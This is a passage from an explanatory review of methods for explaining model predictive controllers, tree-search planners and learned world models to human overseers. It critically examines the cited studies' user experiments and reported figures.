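Non-convex problems are worse, because the solver may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on either side and the solver returns a plan to pass on the left, the multiplier for the left kerb shows what the car would gain from a little more room there, but not whether passing on the right would have been better.

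Soft limits have no multipliers of this kind, because engineers write them into the objective as penalties. If the greenhouse's penalty is twice the square of the number of degrees above 25°C, the controller minimises $u^2 + 2(3-u)^2$, which gives $u = 2$ and a predicted peak of 26°C. Re-solving without the penalty reduces the cooling to 0, so the limit is still the reason for the cooling, even though the plan exceeds it.

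Re-solving can often explain a single decision faithfully, but it relies on the controller's own model, so it won't reveal whether the 28°C is implausible.

### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Naagarajan and colleagues build these tests into Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), a method that writes explanations for operators. Besides multipliers and re-solving, HCA draws evidence from a knowledge graph and an algorithm called PCMCI. The graph, which experts drew up, records how parts of the system affect each other, for example that ventilation lowers temperature. PCMCI searches months of records for delayed patterns, such as heating that follows two hours after the outside temperature drops.

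HCA checks five types of reason in a fixed order: an active safety limit, a lack of workable alternatives, prevention of a future breach, savings, and similarity to past behaviour. It selects the first one with enough support, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, turns it into a written explanation.

Only the multipliers and re-solving come from the decision itself. The controller does not use the graph or the records, so they can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. The researchers also chose the fixed order, which means that if a limit and a saving both contributed, HCA presents the limit as the main reason.

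On the cold morning, HCA's explanation is far more informative than LIME's. It includes the outdoor forecast of 5°C with no sun and the prediction that the greenhouse would be down to 17.5°C by 10:30 without heating. But it also calls 18°C the "minimum safety constraint". The paper describes the controller's safety limit as 14°C, and 18°C as only the bottom of the comfort range. An operator considering overriding the heating would want to know which limit is at risk.

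The paper's main accuracy scores come from a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling system, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering:

| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| HCA without the knowledge graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| HCA without historical patterns | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
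| HCA without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |

The score of 0.478 measures how closely an explanation matches a reference written by a person, in facts and in meaning, not how often explanations are right. The measure correlates at 0.78 with a simple measure of shared word sequences. Naagarajan and colleagues treat that as evidence that their measure is sound, but it might equally mean that explanations score well by using wording similar to the reference. The person who writes the reference can also be wrong about what the solver did.

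The paper concludes that all three sources of evidence are essential. The results for the greenhouse and the building support this, but in the chemical process no removal lowers the score by more than 0.015, and removing the historical patterns improves it. Naagarajan and colleagues suggest that multipliers alone capture most of what matters there. This seems inconsistent with the table, since removing the multipliers also makes almost no difference.

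HCA does badly on the paper's two other measures, faithfulness and relevance. Faithfulness here means the share of statements that the current state or the multipliers support. HCA's faithfulness scores are 0.312, 0.000 and 0.092 across the three systems, while two of the competing methods score above 0.9 on all three. Its relevance scores are 0.217, 0.096 and 0.080. The researchers reply that a correct explanation often cites a forecast, which current readings can't confirm. That is a fair defence of a low faithfulness score, but it is less convincing for the score of zero in the building, where HCA is supposed to cite multipliers.

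The paper also reports accuracy of about 0.88 after calibration for each domain, which mostly means adjusting how large a multiplier must be to count as non-zero. The score rises from 0.394 to 0.894 for the building and reaches 0.880 for the chemical process, which are large gains from moving a cut-off. The greenhouse is excluded because its comfort limits are soft. Elsewhere, the paper reports that using the greenhouse's settings makes the building system at most 1% worse, which contradicts the building's large gain from calibration. Until this discrepancy is explained, the 0.88 is weak evidence.

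The most worrying result, reported in an appendix, is that HCA sometimes mistakes a preventive action for a reaction to current conditions, the error it was built to avoid. Before sunrise, for example, it may attribute the heating to the current lack of sun, when the real reason is a breach predicted two or three hours ahead. The rate of these errors reaches 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. One cause is that cold snaps are too rare for PCMCI to learn from. Another possible cause is that HCA chooses which soft limit to test first by how steeply its penalty rises at the current state. At a comfortable 22°C there is little or no penalty yet, so this order doesn't reflect a breach three steps ahead.

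Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) also rated the explanations out of 5. The average ratings were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts barely agreed about accuracy, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were more consistent in direct comparisons, preferring HCA to LIME 68% of the time for identifying the root cause. Nobody tested whether the explanations help people catch a bad decision, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies with operators to future work.

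The language model, GPT-4o, seems to do more than put the evidence into words, although the paper says that is its only role. The top-ranked cause is right 71% of the time when a fixed template writes the explanation and almost 90% of the time when GPT-4o does, which is a bigger difference than rephrasing alone should make.

The wider field is at a similarly early stage. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and cooling. They judged none ready for industry to adopt, and none reported sustained use in a working building. But they think advisory interfaces around physics-based controllers deserve trials.

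### Turning the planner into a lookup table

Engineers can sometimes avoid explaining a calculation by doing it in advance. In the small greenhouse problem, let $d$ be the peak temperature predicted without cooling. The best action is always:

- If $d$ is 25°C or less, don't cool.
- If $d$ is above 25°C, cool by $d - 25$.

For linear systems with a quadratic cost, engineers can solve the whole planning problem ahead of time, an approach called explicit MPC. The solution divides the system's possible states into regions, each with a simple formula for the action. The controller then only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula.

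The planner has become a very legible reactive policy. The greenhouse rule can also be written as $\max(0, d - 25)$, which a single unit in a common type of neural network can compute. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that such networks can represent any explicit MPC law of this kind exactly. An optimiser, a table and a network can therefore behave identically while giving a person very different information to inspect.

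Karg and Lucia's small example has five regions, few enough for anyone to check, but the number grows quickly as the controller looks further ahead. In *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025), one system has 365 regions when the controller looks 6 steps ahead and 7,819 at 15 steps. Another system, with just four state variables and two inputs, has 57,982.

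Nobody will read a table that long, but explaining a single decision takes only one row. Each row's region corresponds to a particular set of binding limits, so engineers could label the row with the reasons for its decisions. The region's boundaries also show how far conditions would have to change before a different formula applied, which a multiplier doesn't show.

Researchers have also tried to make the whole control law more compact. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) shows that a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch can reproduce a linear MPC law exactly. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) describes a tree that closely approximates the law for a chemical reactor. People can follow a tree one branch at a time, but an oblique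 tree can split on a weighted sum of several variables, which is harder to interpret than a threshold on one variable, such as "above 25°C".

### Explaining a stand-in

Lookup tables don't suit nonlinear controllers, such as those that drive cars. In *ExAMPC*, Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025) train a model to imitate a nonlinear controller's entire predicted path, instead of only its next action, and then apply SHAP to the model. For a racing car that plans 7 seconds ahead, they compress each predicted quantity from 350 points to 15 coefficients with fairly clear meanings, such as the average steering angle over a stretch or how fast it changes.

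SHAP then shows which current measurements affect each coefficient. The plans include only gentle steering at speeds above 300 km/h, and hard acceleration mostly when the car is slow or has just been braking. These patterns are useful to an engineer, but the data come from one lap, so some of them reflect the track. For example, the steering scores are skewed to one side because most corners turn left.

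The explanation is only as faithful to the controller as the imitation is. In automated parking, a basic imitation broke the controller's limits in 8,113 of 57,632 test cases. When Allamaa and colleagues penalised violations during training, the number fell to 556, or about 1% of cases. Since SHAP scores current inputs, it can also show that speed matters without showing which future limit makes it matter.

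One check by Allamaa and colleagues is more reassuring. They trained another model to predict the controller's cost, then raised the controller's weight on speed errors from 3.1 to 20. Speed errors became more important in the SHAP scores, as they should if the scores reflect the real objective. More checks like this would be valuable because the researchers know the right answer in advance. They want to help users without deep technical expertise, but they did not test the explanations on such users.

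### The displayed plan and the executed path

All these methods explain a decision at one moment. But because MPC replans after every step, the path it follows can differ from every plan it has shown.

Suppose the greenhouse has three hours to provide 3 units of cooling before the afternoon peak, and each hour costs the square of the cooling used. The cheapest plan is 1, 1, 1. The controller uses 1 unit in the first hour. Then the forecast peak drops by a degree, so only 1 more unit is needed and the new plan is 0.5, 0.5. After the second hour the forecast goes back up, leaving 1.5 units for the last hour. The cooling actually used was 1, 0.5, 1.5, a sequence that never appeared on the screen. An operator who saw the first plan was misled only about the last two hours.

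A controller's actions can differ from its plan even if its model and forecasts are perfect. Suppose a controller plans three days ahead and must have its air filter clean by the end of each plan. Cleaning gets slightly cheaper the longer it waits, so it schedules the cleaning for day three. The next day, the plan runs to day four, so it moves the cleaning to day four. This repeats every day, so the filter never gets cleaned even though every plan includes a cleaning. Engineers can prevent this by choosing the horizon, final cost and constraints carefully. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this can bring MPC's behaviour close to that of an ideal controller with an unlimited horizon. But an operator can't tell from any single plan whether the engineers have done this.

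To catch this, people need to compare successive plans or analyse the executed path. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) does the latter for robots. It calculates how each term in the cost function affects the first action of every plan, then estimates how those effects combine to determine the route the robot actually follows.

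## Can people follow a tree search and find its mistakes?

A tree search may compare thousands of predicted futures before a single decision, too many for anyone to read. But people might still find mistakes without following all of it, because one impossible prediction shows that something is wrong. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this with an agent that plays a strategy game, in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*. They report finding no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations.

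### A search tree in readable terms

The researchers, at Oregon State University, built the game, Tug of War, on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players decide what to buy without seeing the other's choice. They can build in only one lane at a time, and every building then sends out one unit per wave. The units march down the lane and fight on their own. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

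The agent plans using a human-readable summary of the game, which lists the health of each base, the number of buildings of each type, the agent's unspent money, and how many units of each type are in each quarter of each lane. Three trained components use this summary. A transition model takes the current summary and both players' purchases and predicts the summary 30 seconds later. An action ranker scores the possible purchases, which can number in the tens of thousands. A value function estimates the chance of winning.

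At each decision, the agent takes its own 20 best-ranked purchases and the opponent's 10 best, and predicts the state that each of the 200 combinations leads to. From each state, it continues with 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the opponent's, which gives 200 × 15 = 3,000 end points, each a minute ahead. The value function scores these end points, and the agent passes the scores back to the root and picks the purchase with the best worst case. After two days of training against earlier versions of itself, the agent was probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

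Lam and colleagues don't expect anyone to understand the whole tree. They argue that if the trained components were perfect, the agent would play perfectly, so any bad move must come from a wrong prediction, ranking or value. People can check each of these separately.

The search procedure can be at fault too. The players buy at the same time, but the agent scores each purchase as if the opponent could see it and choose the best response. In plain rock-paper-scissors, an agent that did this would conclude that rock, paper and scissors all lose, and miss that choosing at random gives it an even chance. Its predictions about which hand beats which would all be correct, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

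### What five developers found in four hours

Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers looked for flaws together for about four hours over several sessions, using 13 games that the agent had lost. Their display first showed only the principal variation, and they could then open the next-best purchases and follow those lines too.

They soon learned to skip the early decisions, where nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They looked instead at decisions just before the estimate dropped suddenly, and at decisions where it varied a lot from one purchase to the next. These turned up several kinds of flaw:

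| What the agent predicted | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| A badly damaged base has more health 30 seconds later | Bases never heal |
| The opponent has two immortals on the field | The opponent has no building that produces immortals |
| Different purchases in the top lane change the number of marines in the bottom lane | The lanes are independent |
| The agent might still win after one of its bases has fallen | The game is over |
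| Two nearly identical lines of play destroy different enemy bases | Such a small change should not matter that much |

When the search continues a game past its end, the error can affect the agent's decision. In this example, the agent predicted that its bottom base would have about zero health at the next step, which means defeat. The search still predicted another 30 seconds of play and assigned that impossible state some chance of winning. This number then passed back to the root, where a purchase that led to defeat could rank above a better one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie in the code that builds the tree, which should have stopped the search at the defeat.

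People can recognise all of these errors without knowing anything about neural networks. The errors are also easy to describe in general terms, so the team could write a script to look for similar ones. The script searched every tree from six lost games for bases that gained health. In four of those games, the agent predicted shortly before losing that a base would gain health, sometimes by more than 10%.

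Four out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team ran the script only on defeats. The agent may have made the same error just as often in games it won. The team also did not correct the predictions and rerun the search to see whether the agent would have bought something else.

The study also had no comparison group. The five might have found some of these flaws from replays alone, and nobody knows how many they missed. They had built the system, so they had a good idea of what its networks had probably learned badly. Lam and colleagues chose experts deliberately, reasoning that experts will probably be the first to use such tools. Testing experts first seems reasonable, but a typical overseer knows much less about the agent.

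### Writing rules instead of reading trees

The script suggests a way around the size of the trees. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), puts all the agent's search trees into a database and lets people write rules that the agent's predictions should never break. A rule can describe a single state ("no immortals without a building that makes them") or a change from one state to the next ("no base gains health"). It can also describe a symmetry, such as that swapping the top and bottom lanes should swap the predictions too.

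The developers tried this on one lost game with 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained health. The agent's own top base did so in 2,403. The search also contained 663 states with immortals that no building could have produced, 611 of them at the final decision before the defeat. The same rule for banelings found only two cases. The developers' guess is that the agent rarely bought immortals, which are expensive, and so had little experience with them. (The paper gives the largest tree as 1,227 transitions, which can't be right if 29 trees contain 103,520 between them.)

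Yet this agent wins 80 to 90% of its games against agents that don't plan. An agent can evidently choose well even when its search contains many impossible predictions, perhaps because the errors affect all the options about equally or fall in branches that don't influence the choice. So an overseer who finds an impossible state has found a flaw in the model, but not necessarily a bad decision. To check the decision, someone would have to correct thousands of predictions and search again, whereas the warehouse manager only had to correct the 10% estimate to see that the robot should take the other aisle.

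Lam and colleagues also recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged 98 correct and another 12 reasonable grounds for suspicion. The other 16 were based on a misunderstanding of the game, so they would flag correct predictions as errors. About two thirds of the usable rules were new, rather than variations on examples the students had seen. Some flagged predictions that the agent had a chance of winning in a lane where its base had no health left.

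That is encouraging because the participants were outsiders. However, they knew more about AI than most overseers would, and the study again had no comparison group. The method also needs states that people can read. Lam and colleagues say it cannot be used on planners such as MuZero, a game-playing program that searches over latent states.

### After-action review

The same group had meanwhile started testing people without any training in AI. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. For each decision, the reviewer first writes down what they think should happen, so that they commit to their own view before they see the agent's. They then watch what happens, suggest why, study the agent's search tree, and say what they would change.

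In the first study, 11 students who played strategy games went through this process with trees printed on paper. Most found that it helped them organise their thoughts. But several became sure that the agent had a long-term plan, which it could not have had because its search looked only two decisions ahead. One felt certain that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. Any display of a plan carries this risk, because people are used to other people's plans, which have purposes, and may assume a purpose where the program has only compared numbers.

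The second study comes closest to testing whether the tree itself helps. Twenty-two people reviewed the same agent making the same decisions. Half could explore the search tree, while the other half saw only the possible purchases and the estimated chance of winning with each, which is roughly what an agent without a world model could display.

| | Purchases and values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
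| Observations that drew on the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of a fault or of confusion | 4 | 9 |
| People who made at least one such statement | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The last row comes from Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' summary of their experiments, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*.

What people reported is more interesting than how many reports they made. In all four reports from the group without the tree, people disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example because it had left money unspent. People with the tree made some of these complaints too, but they also compared the agent's predictions with what happened next. One noticed that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines. Another saw that it kept preparing for an attack in the bottom lane while the enemy attacked in the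 top one. They could not have made either criticism from a list of win probabilities.

This is decent evidence for the basic claim about planners, but it comes from a small qualitative study. People who are given more material will naturally refer to it more, and the researchers counted the statements without scoring whether they were correct. Among the 15 people who filled in a workload questionnaire, those with the tree reported less mental effort but more frustration. Of the 21 people whose screens the researchers could analyse, 10 only panned and zoomed, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show first.

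Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI course. Everyone saw the same trees from two decisions, which together contained ten known faults. Five were wrong predictions of the next state, and five were wrong estimates of who would win. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to work through the review questions or to search for problems in their own way.

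| | With review questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

The questions clearly helped. People who used them did better on each of the ten faults, including one that nobody in the other group found. They also spent longer on the task, which may explain some of the gain. A third group that had to spend just as long without the questions would have shown whether it does.

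The low numbers matter more for oversight. Even with the questions, participants found on average between two and three of the ten faults, and more than four in five of their reports matched no known fault. Khanna and colleagues had also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They picked decisions they knew contained faults and told participants that the agent would lose. They cut each tree to five of the 20 purchases, kept every fault visible, and exaggerated some faults because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the originals.

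The task was also harder because a session lasted only two hours, including the tutorial, and the researchers refused to tell participants what counted as a problem. People would presumably do better with more time and clearer instructions. Because both groups saw the tree, the experiment didn't measure how many faults people would have found without one.

Participants who used the review questions could also label the problems they reported. Those who used more labels about predictions, counting or the rules of the game tended to find more faults. Some added up the marines in one state and checked that the next state was consistent. The database rules automate this kind of check, which people can get bored of doing after 20 minutes. It might make sense for people to think of the rules and have software apply them.

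In long games, reviewers also have to choose which decisions to look at. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues redesigned the display so that a reviewer starts with charts of the whole game and then works down to single decisions. They illustrate it with an invented user but real errors from their agent. At one decision, the agent considered two purchases that differed by a single marine, the weakest unit in that game, and gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. Anyone can see that this is suspicious if the display puts the two purchases next to each other.

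### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

The Tug of War agent always builds a tree of the same shape, and each number at the root comes from one particular end point. An overseer who wonders about a number can follow it down the tree. This is not possible with MCTS, in which each number at the root is an average over many simulations. The program repeats four steps:

1. It starts at the current position and moves down the tree, using a selection rule to choose each move, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
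2. It tries that move and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. It estimates the result from there, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by applying a value function.
4. It goes back up the path and updates the visit count and average result of every move on it.

After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. The standard selection rule picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

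$$\bar{v}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{v}_a$ is the average result, for the player whose turn it is, of the simulations that went through move $a$. $n_a$ is the number of those simulations, and $N$ is the total for all moves in the position. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has 80 visits and an average of 0.60, while move B has 20 visits and an average of 0.50. With $c = 1$, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The next simulation therefore goes to B, even though its average is lower, because the program has less data on it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, also gives extra weight to moves that its network rates highly before any search, so its tree reflects these reactive ratings as well as the results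 of the search.

People can easily misread these numbers. A visit count combines how good a move looks with how uncertain the program is about it, and a move may also collect visits because the alternatives are terrible. Averages are even easier to misread, because they depend on how long the search has run. Suppose a move wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth. A competent opponent will find the tenth, so the move is bad. But after ten simulations, one for each reply, its average is 0.9. If the next 90 simulations all follow the losing reply, the average falls to 9/100 = 0.09. Someone who checked after only ten simulations would have thought the move was excellent.

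A move that is certain to win can also have an average score well below the maximum. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) shows a position from the board game Breakthrough in which the program has proved that its move wins by force. The move's average is still only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, because it includes simulations from before the program found the proof.

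### Statistics as explanations

Kowalski and colleagues look for better material for explanations in common additions to MCTS. Programmers use these additions to make the search stronger, but they also record facts that an explanation can include. One addition keeps track of which positions the search has solved, so the program can report that a move "leads to a proven win in 2 turns". This explanation is close to ideal because it gives a reason for the move that anyone who knows the rules can verify.

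Other additions record how well a move does in general or as a reply to a particular move. In another Breakthrough position, the chosen move had a poor average across all simulations but a very good one as a reply to the opponent's last move. A player could learn from this that the move is a response to something specific. The system uses no game-specific knowledge, so it works for any of more than 1,400 games.

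The results can be baffling when the statistics are less clear-cut. In a position from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning. According to its explanation, 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best by 45 percentage points. Taken literally, these figures mean the program passed up a certain win. It did so because the other move had a slightly worse AMAF score, which counts every simulation in which the player made that move, even much later in the game.

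The AMAF score did influence the search, so the explanation may well be faithful. But it leaves out how little evidence there was for the other estimates, which is what a reader most needs to know. The search ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the other 220 moves. Winning every one of a handful of simulations is weak evidence that a move has a "100% chance" of winning. Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

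### Questions in logic

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, start from the questions people ask. In their example, a transit service uses MCTS to assign passengers to vehicles, and a dispatcher with no technical background wants to know whether a passenger will arrive on time. The system has templates for such questions and turns each into a formula that it can check against the tree:

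$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated arrival time, $t_d$ is the time the passenger requested, and $t_a$ is the permitted delay. $A$ means "on every branch" and $G$ means "at every point along the branch". The system tests each state in the tree, records how far any state violates the condition, and inserts the results into a template sentence. In one example, the system reports that it simulated about 150 futures and that the passenger would arrive late in about 10% of them, by 23 minutes on average, because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first.

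A dispatcher can act on that answer, and the figures come straight from the search. The logic is also exact, but "on every branch" covers only the branches that the search grew, and MCTS leaves most possibilities unexplored by design. The passenger could still arrive late even if no simulation contains a late arrival. The 10% likewise depends on which futures the search sampled.

An and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who rated these explanations well above two alternatives for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. These ratings are self-reported and don't measure what people understood.

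The templates also limit what people can ask. An, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, add a language model so that users can phrase questions freely, but the system still translates each question into logic before it consults the tree. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, think even this approach takes too much work. They point to LogiEx, an explainer that also combines a language model with logic. Experts have to define its question types, logic templates and variables by hand, and may have to redo some of this after even a small change to the planning problem.

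### A language model reads the tree

Lu and colleagues built a system that omits the logic and has a language model, Llama 3.3, write the answer from the user's question and the tree's recorded statistics. They tested it on FrozenLake, a small puzzle in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice often sends the agent in a direction it did not choose.

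Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions for the test. The model correctly identified the state a question was about in 20 cases, but the action in only 15. Fifteen of the 21 final answers (71%) passed all the keyword checks, which test whether an answer mentions the agent's choice, the action the user asked about and the risk. The checks don't test whether the answer's claims are true. Lu and colleagues leave user studies for later.

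The paper prints one answer in full, to the question of why the agent chose to go left. The answer first explains why the agent rejected the alternatives, then lists the data:

| Action | Average value | Risk given in the explanation | Risk given in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | none | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The answer gives two different risks for going down, 34.1% and 78.4%. It says the agent rejected this action because its risk of 34.1% was high. If 34.1% is correct, going down is much safer than going left, which has a risk of 58.4%, and the explanation wrongly treats the safer action as the riskier one. If 78.4% is correct, the conclusion is right but the number given to support it is wrong. A user can't tell which is the case without looking at the tree, and the system was supposed to make that unnecessary.

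Lu and colleagues criticise this answer for being long and ignoring the fourth possible action, but they don't comment on the two figures. An answer like this can also pass a check that only tests whether risk is mentioned. The logic-based systems have an advantage here, because An and colleagues' templates take their numbers directly from the calculation.

The explanation would be doubtful even if the numbers were consistent. The agent picked the action with the best average value, and risk affected the choice only by changing that average. Going right is barely riskier than going left, so "the agent avoided risk" is at best a loose description of a choice between values of −0.733 and −0.761.

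### Moves the search neglected

People are most likely to ask "why not?" about a move that they expected and the program ignored, but a search tree contains the least information about those moves. In the Tug of War studies, several people wanted to know why the agent had not spent all its money. The tree did not contain a ready answer, because the agent has no category for "spend everything" and the ranker may have discarded most purchases of that kind before the search began.

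When the recorded tree has too little information about the option a user asks about, the planner in both An and colleagues' transit system and Lu and colleagues' language-model system runs more simulations from that point, and the explainer uses the new results. This is useful, but the answer is then no longer a record of the decision, because it relies on results the planner didn't have when it decided.

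Suppose a dispatcher asks why the planner did not pick the green bus. At the time of the decision, the green bus had four simulations with an average of 0.3, against 0.6 for the bus the planner chose. The explainer now runs 400 more simulations, and the average for the green bus settles at 0.4. It reports that the green bus was worse. That is true and sounds like the reason, but the planner had almost none of this evidence when it dropped the green bus after four bad results.

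If the average settles at 0.7 instead, the planner made a mistake and the new search has found it. Extra simulations therefore help someone who wants to catch errors, but they can mislead someone who wants to know why the planner acted as it did, perhaps after an accident. An explainer could serve both people by showing the old and new figures side by side.

As with re-solving in predictive control, the new search also inherits any error in the planner's model.

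### Does the best line show why a move is best?

A principal variation leaves out the replies that refute rejected moves, and often the reason for its first move as well. Suppose a chess program moves a rook to threaten checkmate, and the opponent's best reply is to push a pawn that stops it. The principal variation contains the rook move, the pawn move and whatever follows, but not the checkmate, because the pawn move prevents it. A strong player sees the threat anyway, and a weaker one can find it by trying a different reply and watching what the program does.

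Other reasons are not in any branch. Every line that stops before the end of the game ends with a number from the value function, and the tree doesn't show how that number was produced. A participant in Dodge and colleagues' second study asked, "Where does the % come from?" and could not have found the answer anywhere in the search.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that may go beyond what human players know. They picked positions that exemplify each concept and presented them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

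So at least some of what makes AlphaZero's moves good seems to be a pattern that recurs across many positions, and strong players can learn it from well-chosen examples. A single search tree is a poor place to look for this pattern because the tree covers only one position. But the sample was only four grandmasters, who are very unlike ordinary overseers. Solving more positions is also closer to predicting the program's moves than to explaining them. Chess players often learn to find each other's moves without being able to say what is good about them.

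## What do the learned models inside planners represent?

The developers of the Tug of War agent could tell when its predictions were wrong because it predicted named features of the game. For example, anyone who knows the game would recognize an error if the agent predicted that a damaged base would gain health. But many planners for games and robots now learn world models that predict latent states, which are vectors of unlabeled numbers, so it is hard for a person to tell when a prediction is wrong.

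### Named variables, images and latent states

World models vary widely in how much of a prediction a person can read:

| What the model predicts | Example | What a person can check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Named variables | Temperatures in a refinery, marines in Tug of War | Whether each value is plausible |
| Images or video | A robot arm lifting a cup | Whether the scene looks right |
| Latent states | A vector standing for a position in Go | Almost nothing |

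Images may be a good compromise because anyone can look at them, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a predicted video can look coherent while breaking the physical constraints that decide whether an action will work. A robot's grip on a cup, for example, may depend on a few millimetres of contact that take up hardly any pixels. People can also have trouble telling generated video from real video. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which people compared short clips of the game Doom with clips of a generated version. They picked out the real game only 58–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

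Latent states take less computation to predict and search over than images, but *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* notes that they are harder to audit. A latent state may contain only what training required and leave out the shapes, objects and forces a person would use to judge whether a prediction is plausible.

Engineers have good reasons to accept this drawback. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two planners in a simple simulated task. They differ only in whether the model predicts the next observation or a latent version of it. The observations include random features unrelated to the agent's actions, and a model that predicts whole observations has to try to predict these too. The latent planner handled more noise and longer tasks better, with the largest advantage on tasks that needed 25 steps.

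Few researchers offer named variables as an alternative. *From Generation to Simulation* found that only 6 of 163 systems let users look up named facts about the simulated world while it runs, such as an object's position or mass. The survey evaluated these systems as replacements for simulators, so the count is little evidence of how well they plan. But it suggests that an overseer who wants such facts will usually have to extract them from something else.

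### Equal values, different predictions

A planner can choose well without a model that is right about everything, as long as the model is right about how good each option is. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make this idea precise. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in state $s$, meaning the total reward an agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ be the value that the model predicts. For a set of policies $\Pi$, the model is value equivalent to the real environment if

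$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \in \Pi$$

The formula puts no condition on the predicted states themselves. They can be wrong in any way that leaves the values unchanged.

Take the warehouse robot again, and let the reward be minus the number of seconds a trip takes. Suppose that its original estimates are right this time, including the 10% chance of a blockage in the short aisle. Model A predicts exactly this. Model B predicts that the short aisle is always clear and always takes 26 seconds. If the robot's only policies are to take one aisle or the other, and to wait if it meets a pallet, both models are value equivalent:

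| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trip through the short aisle | 20 seconds, or 80 if blocked | 26 seconds |
| Chance of meeting a pallet | 10% | 0% |
| Expected time, short aisle | 26 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Expected time, long aisle | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

A floor manager who saw model B's predictions would find two mistakes, because pallets do block the aisle and a clear run takes 20 seconds. Correcting these mistakes would not change the decision.

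Now suppose a blocked robot can also turn back and reach the station in another 25 seconds instead of 60. The real expected time of this policy is 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 22.5 seconds. Model B still predicts 26, because the robot never meets a pallet there and so never turns back. Once $\Pi$ includes turning back, model B is no longer value equivalent, and a robot that planned with it would miss the improvement.

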